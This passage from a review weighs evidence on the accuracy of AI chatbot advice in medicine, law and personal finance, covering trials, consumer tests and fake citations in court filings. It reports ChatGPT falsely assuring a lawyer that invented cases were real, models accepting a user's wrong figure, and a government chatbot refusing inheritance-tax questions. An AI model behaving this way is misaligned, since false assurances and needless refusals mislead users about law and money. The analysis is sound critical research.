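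Neither side tested its claim about real conversations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient could check or report, and that in real use the patient would reply. This fairly describes triage, but Bean's participants could reply as often as they liked and still chose no better than people with a search engine. A trial in which people consult a current chatbot about developing emergencies would be more informative than another comparison of formats.

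Newer chatbots did better on respiratory questions in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its 150 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each chatbot's 50 high-risk answers, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The questions and scoring differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the lower rates don't measure progress since January.

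### A case of bromide poisoning

Kopka and colleagues cite a case from the medical literature in which a ChatGPT user went to hospital with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on how to reduce salt intake.

A case like this shows that the harm is possible and how it can happen, but not how often, because it doesn't include a count of the people who asked similar questions. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to Riddle, so even a very rare error could injure many people. Doctors write up unusual poisonings, but nobody is likely to publish the case of a person who waited two days too long to see a doctor. Unless the conversation survives, a case report also can't establish whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice or the patient misunderstood what it said.

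Cases in which people benefited have the same limits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, after an AI tool checked her work, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have sent the child home without the tool. In her case, however, researchers also ran a trial of the tool.

### An AI check on clinicians in Kenya

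The tool, AI Consult, runs at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o checks it for errors and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. All the officers who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial". In follow-up calls, 3.8%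 of patients whose officers had the tool and 4.3% of the other patients said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers came mainly from Penda, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI, which made the model, and both had an interest in the result. The physicians also judged care from written records, which the tool could have improved more than the care itself by prompting officers to write fuller notes.

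In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. An expert panel decided which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. There were failures in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't.

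After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the unadjusted result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, and another had 90 and 585. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. About 98% of patients in each group recovered without a failure, so even a useful tool could have made only a small difference.

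The records did improve again, with reviewers of 2,000 visits more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Better decisions in the records may not change patients' outcomes within two weeks, particularly if most would have recovered anyway.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases and ignored it in 232, and the experts thought the officers' decisions about the advice were justified in just 284. Much of the possible benefit depended on whether the officer took the advice, as it did with the American physicians who left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Six patients in the trial died and 27 were hospitalized, and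 the independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

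## Legal answers: lay preference, expert checks and court filings

People often find out whether legal advice was right only when a court, council or landlord responds, which may take months. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) measured how willing lay people were to act on legal advice from a language model and from a lawyer, in three experiments with 288 UK residents.

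The researchers wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a Reddit forum for British legal advice. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the six in their own field. One lawyer was a coauthor, but according to the paper, none of the three had seen GPT-4o's answers or knew the study's design. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers by GPT-4o and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

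| Group | Participants | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the average gap between a person's two ratings, divided by how much that gap varies from person to person. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 71% of people in the first group and 64% in the last gave GPT-4o the higher average. The average gaps were only a quarter to half a point on a nine-point scale, and participants were fairly confident about acting on either kind of advice.

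The preference for GPT-4o largely disappeared when participants knew the source, mainly because the lawyers' ratings rose. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer. The evidence that knowing the source changed ratings is weak, since the test was only just significant (p = 0.04) and the two groups contained different people. But participants who knew that GPT-4o had written the advice didn't rate it lower, unlike the readers of medical advice in Reis and colleagues' experiments.

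In the third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or a language model had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would pick out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170), so length can't explain why readers preferred them. They were also harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. Readers may also have preferred GPT-4o's answers because three of the 18 began with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". The researchers deleted these phrases for the third experiment, but not for the first two.

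Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether any of the advice was correct. They reasonably consider accuracy irrelevant to how willing people are to act on advice, but without that check the study can't show whether readers preferred the better advice.

The paper's examples suggest that the difference could matter. One person's council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on timber, and GPT-4o's answer was to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed GPT-4o's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build. In another question, somebody's father had a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o's answer used that name as if it were a real statute, while the lawyer presumed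 that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. The paper doesn't give ratings for individual answers, so we can't tell whether readers noticed.

### Wrong answers and unsupported citations

Researchers have mostly checked legal answers about American law. In *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), general-purpose models gave false information on 58% to 82% of legal queries. The study tested chatbots without a legal database and is now mainly of historical interest. Legal publishers have since sold tools that search a collection of cases and statutes, then give the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant American publishers, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

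Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* and classed two kinds of failure as hallucinations. An answer is *incorrect* if it contains any inaccurate information, and *misgrounded* if what it says is true but the source it cites doesn't support it. For example, if someone asks whether the American constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "No" is incorrect, while "Yes" with a citation of *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded.

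A misgrounded answer may do no harm to a person who only wants to know the rule. But a lawyer who copies it into a court filing has stated the law correctly and given the judge an authority that doesn't support the point. Readers can easily miss the problem because the link leads to a real case, which they have to read to see the mismatch. People may also approve of citations they never open, as public votes for chatbot answers with more citations suggest.

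The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, regraded 48 and agreed on 85%.

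| Tool, tested in spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Incorrect or misgrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

An incomplete answer is a refusal or a correct statement without a source, and a lawyer can at least see that something is missing. Among the remaining answers, 21% of Lexis+ AI's, 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were incorrect or misgrounded. So although Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both have 17% in the table, a lawyer can trust a full answer with citations much more when it comes from Lexis+ AI. All three tools had lower error rates than GPT-4 without a database.

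Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. A single false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, so longer answers are more likely to be counted as one. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept its error rate per word, about 31% of its full answers would have contained a false statement. By this rough calculation, length explains less than half of the difference in hallucination rates between the tools.

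Many of the errors were about what cases had decided. One Westlaw answer was that the Supreme Court had found a broadcasting policy on "fleeting expletives" arbitrary, when the court had found the opposite. Another was that a Nebraska court had reversed a Supreme Court decision, which is impossible on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited the case in which Missouri's highest court struck it down. Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues think the software may have been removing citations that Westlaw's own system had flagged as bad law, which would have hidden the source of the statements that most needed checking.

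The researchers also looked for likely causes by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had found. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's failures, while poor searches contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's. Agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any tool's failures and to none of Westlaw's. The tools often corrected false assumptions in the questions.

### The publishers' objections

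The first version of the study, in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's practice guides, on research it wasn't designed for. This was a fair criticism of the comparison, but LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, reports that the company had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran the same questions on it in late May. LawNext reported in June that Westlaw gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

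Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Counting every incomplete answer as acceptable would raise Westlaw's figure in Magesh and colleagues' test to only 67%. Both figures could be right if customers mostly ask easier questions. The researchers say they chose difficult questions and their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, since only the publishers know what lawyers ask.

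Hallucination rates were high even on general research questions, which are the ordinary use of these products. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false assumption, though this was partly because the researchers counted some refusals on those questions as correct.

LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, objected to the definition, telling LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. LexisNexis promises that a linked citation leads to a real document, but that document may not support the answer. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by another judge.

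In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, argues for the word "errors" because people often take "hallucination" to mean a fabrication, which is only one kind of error. He also says that the debate has neglected how much harm errors do and how useful an answer with an error can be. Magesh and colleagues did not grade harm in their study, and they accept that a flawed answer may be a good start to a lawyer's research. The harm then depends on whether the lawyer reads the cited cases.

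These rates are now old. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, just after the researchers had finished testing the previous one. The article appeared in a journal in 2025 with the same test results, and people still quote them as current. LLRX (2026), a law and technology site, revisited them in April 2026, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that legal research systems hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%". It also cites a 2026 federal appeals case, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of the problem. But those figures are for products from spring 2024, and the tools lawyers use in late 2026 may have very different rates.

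### Invented cases in court filings

*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-known example of a lawyer accepting a chatbot's answer and a court later checking it. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for court decisions that would help Mata's case, and in March 2023 a colleague signed and filed a response that relied on its results.

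Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. Mata's lawyers filed what looked like excerpts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had replied that the case was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, where a quick search would have shown that it didn't exist.

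In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the fake cases after the court questioned them. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. According to Vaquill AI, a software vendor, it listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. A copy of Charlotin's page from April listed 1,352.

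People representing themselves account for most of the cases, Hicks writes. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites a LawDistrict analysis that puts their share of the American cases at 60%. Of the 3,609 errors in the filings that the analysis sorted, 53% were invented cases, 26% were false descriptions of real cases, and 20% were quotations that don't appear in the cited decision.

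Invented cases probably make up a smaller share of all the legal errors chatbots produce than of the errors people catch. Anyone can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but a judge or opposing lawyer has to read the real decision closely to catch a false description of it. Many of the mistakes that Magesh and colleagues found in the research tools were of this second kind.

### Why the count gives no error rate

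Nobody knows how many court filings were prepared with AI help, including those with no mistakes, so an error rate can't be calculated. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* points to this difficulty in its title. If, for illustration, AI had helped with 100,000 American filings, the 1,492 listed cases would be about 1.5% of them. If it had helped with ten million, they would be about 0.015%. We can't tell from the database which is closer to the truth.

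The number of filings with errors is also uncertain. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. An error is listed only if someone notices it, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision, so a false citation is left out if the parties settle first.

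The list's growth is equally hard to interpret. Legal Reader reports 526 American cases for 2025 and 574 for the first half of 2026. The count could rise even if chatbots were making fewer mistakes, because more people are using them and courts are watching more closely. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

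For the same reason, the 60% share doesn't show that people without lawyers make more errors per filing. They may use AI for more of their filings, or judges may treat their mistakes differently. The share does suggest that these litigants are exposed to AI errors, since they have nobody to check a draft before it reaches the court.

### Preference and correctness measured on different answers

The preference for GPT-4o's legal advice and the 33% error rate come from different studies, so together they don't show that people prefer advice that is wrong a third of the time. The participants who preferred GPT-4o's advice were British lay people reading short answers about fences and parking. The 33% comes from an American research tool for lawyers, tested on questions chosen to be hard. Nobody knows how often GPT-4o's advice in Schneiders and colleagues' study was wrong, and it could have been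 more accurate than the lawyers' advice.

Even for a single tool, the share of accepted answers that are wrong could vary widely with the same average acceptance and error rates. Suppose readers accept 80 of every 100 answers from a tool that gets 33 wrong. If all 20 rejected answers are wrong, 13 of the 80 accepted answers are wrong, or 16%. If readers accept every wrong answer, the share is 33 of 80, or 41%. The true figure depends on whether readers reject the same answers that experts do.

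Schneiders and colleagues published all 36 answers and every participant's ratings, so lawyers who didn't know the source of each answer could grade the answers and compare their grades with the ratings. Only 18 of the answers are by GPT-4o, so the result would be imprecise, but it would show whether readers were more confident about acting on the correct ones.

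## Financial, tax and consumer-rights answers

Answers about money and consumer rights are fairly easy to check, because the tax allowance or refund rule is usually written down. Consumer organisations have done much of the checking. Which? ran the best-known test in September 2025 and published it on 18 November. It gave six AI tools overall scores, from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. Some news reports treated these scores like exam results.

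### What an overall score counts

Which? asked its questions from a British internet address, using a clean browser each time. Its experts, among them staff from its money and legal helplines, marked each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and ethical responsibility. A health answer could gain marks for ethical responsibility by prominently warning the reader to see a doctor first.

The overall score combines all five qualities, so it isn't the share of answers that are correct. Suppose an expert marks each quality out of five. An answer that gets most of a tax rule wrong but is clear, relevant, apparently useful and full of sensible warnings might get 1 for accuracy and 4 for each of the others, a total of 17 out of 25, or 68%. A correct answer that is hard to follow might get 5 for accuracy and 3 for each of the others, which gives the same score. A tool could therefore score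 68% without giving a single correct answer.

Some newspapers misread the results this way. The Star's *'Glaring errors': You still can't trust any AI answer, research shows* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, credits Perplexity with "72% correct answers". *KI-Chatbots um Rat gefragt*, in the German regional newspaper Volksstimme, does the same and names the product-testing organisation Stiftung Warentest as its source. For five of the six tools, the scores in both articles also differ by a point from those Which? published. MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025) calls the 71% a "reliability score", which is less specific but still suggests that the tool was right 71% of the time.

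In 2026 Which? ran another test, on personal finance only. It put 15 popular questions to the free versions of five tools and gave each answer up to 20 marks for accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility. It published the mark for each quality.

| Tool | 2025 overall score | 2026 accuracy mark | 2026 overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 58% | 60% |
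| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 61% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 67% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 58% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

The 2026 overall scores are all within two points of the accuracy marks, so good presentation didn't hide much inaccuracy on average. That may be because experts who find a mistake also mark the answer down for usefulness and honesty. The accuracy marks don't show what share of answers were correct. ChatGPT would get 58% if every answer were a little more than half right, or if 58% of its answers were perfect and the rest worthless.

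Perplexity came first in 2025 and joint last in 2026, partly because it scored only 47% for ethical responsibility. The questions, the marking scheme and the models had all changed, so this doesn't show that Perplexity got worse. Google reasonably objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample. One percentage point of accuracy is three marks out of 300, so a single answer could account for the difference between Gemini and Copilot. In the 2025 comparison, Which? scaled up the score for Google's AI Overviews to make up for unanswered questions. This would inflate the score if Google tends to show AI Overviews for easier questions.

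Josh Wilson, the data journalist who ran the 2026 test, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?*, a Which? podcast, that the test was a snapshot and that somebody entering the same questions wouldn't get exactly the same responses. He argued that there would still be "enormous scope for harm" if only one user in 10 or 20 got answers like these. That is a good reason to publish the bad answers, but a single run can't show whether they occur one time in 20 or nearly every time.

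### How the answers went wrong

According to Laughlin, ChatGPT and Copilot missed the planted mistake in the ISA question, but Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the allowance to £20,000. Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested where to put the other £5,000. ChatGPT and Copilot may have gone along with the user's figure or simply not checked it, and one question isn't enough to tell which. Either way, a saver who sincerely asked this question would struggle to notice the error, because they would already believe the allowance was £25,000.

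Several other wrong answers applied a rule to everyone when it holds only for some people. When the testers asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT answered that it is mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. According to Which?, the requirement applies to travellers who need a visa, which UK residents don't. Copilot wrongly answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when flights are cancelled or delayed. The broadband answers claiming that customers can leave any contract without penalty had the same fault.

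In the 2026 test, ChatGPT and Gemini gave travel insurance rules from the wrong country. The testers asked about cover for people with existing medical conditions, without mentioning that they were in the UK. Both chatbots answered that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years.

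These mistakes could get equally low accuracy marks, but they would cost people very different amounts. Someone who believed ChatGPT about the Schengen area would buy a policy they might have wanted anyway, while someone who used the American period might fail to declare an illness and discover the mistake only when making a claim.

All the tools suggested that passengers get compensation for disruption only if it was the airline's fault. Laughlin explains that the airline has to prove extraordinary circumstances, and may still owe money if it could reasonably have done more to get passengers to their destination on time. A passenger who believed the tools would probably not claim, so nothing would happen later to reveal the error, and they might well remember the answer as helpful.

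Some of the criticisms were not about false statements. Gemini advised someone with a bad builder to withhold payment. Which? advises against this because it can lead to deadlock and might put the customer in breach of contract. That is a judgement about tactics, and another expert might have marked the answer less harshly. On tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to firms that charge high fees alongside the free government service. Even if the text was accurate, a reader could lose money by clicking on the wrong link. Which? acknowledges that ordinary search engines also show advertisements for overpriced services, but it didn't mark search results for the same questions, so we can't tell whether the chatbots were worse.

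A balanced answer can also do harm. For *Can you rely on AI for money advice?* (2024), the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE put four questions from someone in financial trouble to ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. Asked whether payday loans are good, ChatGPT listed pros, including quick cash and no credit check, and cons. Meta AI and Gemini warned against the loans. Ally Stuart, a financial counsellor who read the responses, called the supposedly balanced presentation "fundamentally dangerous" because desperate people may not consider the long term. Arthur Lee, another counsellor, said that someone who wants a payday loan to buy food may need to hear about emergency food relief. A chatbot would need to know what the loan is for to suggest this.

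When users presented as Australian asked about paying the rent or mortgage, ChatGPT and Meta AI also directed them to American services, while Gemini named Australia's National Debt Helpline. CHOICE did not score the answers, and 12 would be too few to estimate an error rate. They do show that chatbots were already giving answers for the wrong country two years before Which? found the same problem.

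Outdated information was common in the 2026 test. ChatGPT referred people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, and Copilot and Google AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Anyone who tried to contact the defunct service would quickly learn of the mistake, but someone who used the old tax rate might not find out until after they had sold an investment. ChatGPT also listed a savings product that had never existed.

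The tools sometimes linked to weak sources or didn't follow the ones they listed. In 2025 an AI Overview about when to book flights relied on a three-year-old Reddit discussion, and Copilot listed the consumer organisation Which? as a source for a travel answer but followed other research instead. Readers who saw Which? listed would have been reassured for no good reason.

### What the companies replied

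Google told Which? that Gemini prompts users to double-check information and recommends professionals for legal, medical and financial matters. Google also said it uses cases where AI Overviews misread a web page to improve the feature. Microsoft said that Copilot's answers include linked citations and that people should verify the answers. OpenAI recommended ChatGPT's search tool for consumer research and described GPT-5, then its default model, as its most accurate yet. Meta did not comment, and Perplexity gave no substantive reply.

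OpenAI replied to the 2026 test that its own trials with search switched on had produced different results. That could easily be true, because answers vary a lot with settings and between runs. The other replies mostly leave the checking to the user. Checking every statement against its source would make chatbots much less convenient, and users who check only what looks doubtful would miss errors like the Schengen claim, which looks like an ordinary travel rule. A third of the people Which? surveyed believed that AI draws on authoritative sources, so they may see little reason to check.

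### General trust and trust in one document

In the Which? survey, 51% of adults used AI to search the web, and 47% of those users trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Among frequent users, 65% did. Which? concluded that there was a "worrying mismatch" between trust and the standard of the answers. But the 47% and 64% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of people and the second is an average mark given by experts. The respondents also weren't rating the answers that the experts marked.

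We also can't tell from the survey why frequent users trust AI more. Frequent use may make people less careful, people who already trust AI may use it more, or some may have tested it on subjects they know and been satisfied.

Euroconsumers' *The misleading maze of Bing Chat* reports a survey in which only 31% of ChatGPT users considered it a reliable tool for information, but 73% were satisfied with the reliability of the answers they had received. Surveys of general trust alone could therefore miss how readily people accept the particular answers they receive.

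Euroconsumers, a group of European consumer organisations, tested Bing Chat, the predecessor of Copilot. Its members in Italy, Spain, Portugal and Belgium each asked the chatbot which vacuum cleaner that member organisation had recommended as the best. All four answers were wrong. The marking was reliable because each organisation knew its own recommendation, but four questions about vacuum cleaners are too few to estimate an error rate.

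eTrade for all's *Can we trust AI chatbots?* describes an experiment in which consumer experts tried several chatbots. Every chatbot produced some kind of hallucination, but 64% of the experts said they would use the chatbot again. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a tool can be worth using again if its errors are rare or easy to spot. The result would have been more informative if the organisers had compared each expert's willingness to return with the errors in that expert's own session.

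In *Waarom juristen niet kunnen worden vervangen door AI* (Why lawyers cannot be replaced by AI), a study from HAN, a Dutch university of applied sciences, ten people worked on a consumer-law case about a sofa that had developed faults after two years. They used ChatGPT to find out their rights, write a complaint to the seller and draft a summons, the document that starts a court case. All ten produced a usable letter within 15 minutes. Five drafted a summons, and the best draft had only six of the 14 elements that Dutch law requires. A court can declare a summons like that void.

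Participants rated their trust in the letters at 8.1 out of 10 on average, in the summonses at 7.7 and in AI in general at 6.4. So they trusted the defective summonses nearly as much as the good letters. One person said after finishing that the summons seemed well put together. The groups were tiny, though, and ChatGPT had warned everyone that a summons needs care. Several participants said they would ask a professional to check theirs before using it, and three would have given theirs to a bailiff after checking it themselves. Dutch bailiffs review a summons for formal requirements, so they would probably have caught these errors before the hearing, although the researcher thinks that correcting such a draft would take a bailiff longer than writing a new one.

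### Two standards of accuracy: 43% and 90%

The largest test of financial answers gives a much lower figure than Which? does. Saturn, a British company that makes software for financial advisers, commissioned it in July 2026. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, an experienced paraplanner, who prepares financial plans for advisers, tested 18 models on 121 questions, asking each question five times and collecting more than 10,000 responses. An answer passed only if it included every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. Of the answers from the 17 current models, 43% passed. The pass rate was 54% on simple questions and 12% on harder ones with several steps.

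Accuracy scores depend heavily on the marking rule. If a complete answer needs five essential points and a model gets each one right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all five will be right in only 44% of its answers. Which? awarded partial marks, so it would probably give such a model a high accuracy mark.

The rule also groups very different failures together. One model gave the standard advice to pay off the highest-interest debts first, but did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax can have much worse consequences, which is a dangerous omission. Another answer gave a student a made-up rule that her loan repayments would stop if she left the UK for good. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) describes all the failures as wrong answers, and the headline of Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* says that chatbots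 get most financial questions wrong. It would be more accurate to say that 57% were wrong or incomplete. Saturn sells to the advisers whom chatbots might replace, so it has some interest in a strict rule, although such a rule is defensible for pension advice that could trigger a tax charge of up to £17,500.

Paid models passed about 51% of the time and free ones 37%. Mint also reports that the models rarely expressed uncertainty, so wrong answers sounded much like right ones. Their difficulty with complicated questions is consistent with research cited in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026). That research found that language models' recommendations were broadly in line with established financial principles but less reliable on the subtler parts of household planning, which depend on a family's circumstances.

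The British government's own chatbot has a far better figure. Which? reports that it reached 90% accuracy in its final testing. The chatbot is part of the Gov.uk app and answers only from official guidance. Which? writer Ruby Flanagan asked it about tax on rental income. The answer correctly covered the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the deadline for registering. It left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction, and that landlords earning over £50,000 have had to follow new digital reporting rules since April 2026. When she asked about the digital rules directly, the chatbot gave the thresholds and dates. The rental answer would pass a test that looks only for false statements but fail Saturn's standard.

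The chatbot also refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, however she phrased the question. Refusing is safer than guessing, but it makes the 90% figure harder to interpret. A chatbot can be accurate on the questions it answers while declining the hardest ones, which people then have to take elsewhere.

Taxpayers who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC, the British tax authority, may be bound by its own incorrect advice if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. Which? thinks a chatbot's error is unlikely to meet these conditions, because the app repeatedly shows reminders to check the official guidance. Moffatt won against Air Canada, even though the airline's chatbot had also linked to the correct rule.

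### Investors who rated their advisers

None of these tests compares readers' ratings with the quality of their decisions across many people. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) did this in a laboratory. Its 64 participants were recruited at a university and had to be interested in investing, and 60 of them provided usable data.

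Each participant played an assigned investor, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends, in conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four stocks with the participant, one at a time. The participant ranked the stocks by how much they would want to invest in each, and afterwards rated the chatbot on a seven-point scale. A financial expert had already scored each stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. The researchers compared the participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match exactly, 0 on average if the participant ranks at random, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

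All the advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then. In one study, 29 people tried both a basic adviser and one that used the preferences from the first conversation. In the other, 31 people tried two personalised advisers, one extroverted and agreeable, the other conscientious, reserved and rather anxious.

| Adviser | Match with the expert's ranking | Satisfaction | Emotional trust | Willingness to use |
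|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

People who used the basic adviser ended up with rankings barely better than chance, yet they gave it 5.3 out of 7 for satisfaction. They rated it about as highly as the personalised adviser for understanding their needs (5.76 against 5.72), although it had no information about those needs when they discussed the stocks. The personalised adviser scored significantly higher on only one of the seven ratings, providing the necessary financial knowledge.

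Takayanagi and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between the two personalities. Their abstract says that users were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and had more emotional trust in it, even though its advice was worse. The ratings support only part of this. The differences in satisfaction (p = 0.18) and in emotional trust among all participants (p = 0.60) could easily be due to chance. Emotional trust was significantly higher only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well. However, people were clearly more willing to use the extroverted adviser (p = 0.005).

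The evidence that its advice was worse is also weak. The average match differed by 0.14 between the two advisers, which is less than the drop from 1 to 0.8 caused by swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of four stocks. If participants' scores varied as much as those of random rankings, a difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in three. The paper doesn't report a significance test for it.

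Some independent evidence supports the idea that manner affected the advice. The extroverted adviser used significantly more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. The researchers read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser focused on a stock's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser was more balanced. People described the extroverted adviser as clear and assertive and the other as less confident. The same cheerfulness may also have made people want to use an adviser that told them less about the risks.

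The study also shows how an adviser can mislead people by misunderstanding them. A human expert correctly identified 85% of investors' preferences, and the chatbots identified 70%. For the investor who liked risk, the chatbots identified 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Some errors arose because participants confused terms such as growth stocks and value stocks, and others because the model recorded preferences that nobody had expressed. The correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.48 when the personalised adviser had understood the investor and −0.23 when it hadn't.

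Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a misinformed adviser actively directs people to the wrong stocks. Judging from the published averages, the −0.23 result comes from only about seven people, too few to distinguish it from random ranking. Participants who explained the investor's wishes badly might also have ranked the stocks badly without any adviser. The study had no group that ranked the stocks without help, so the claim that the personalised adviser is "better than no help at all" is also a guess.

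Because the participants were playing a role, none of them had money at stake or followed the stocks afterwards. The expert's ranking measures suitability for the investor, not profit.

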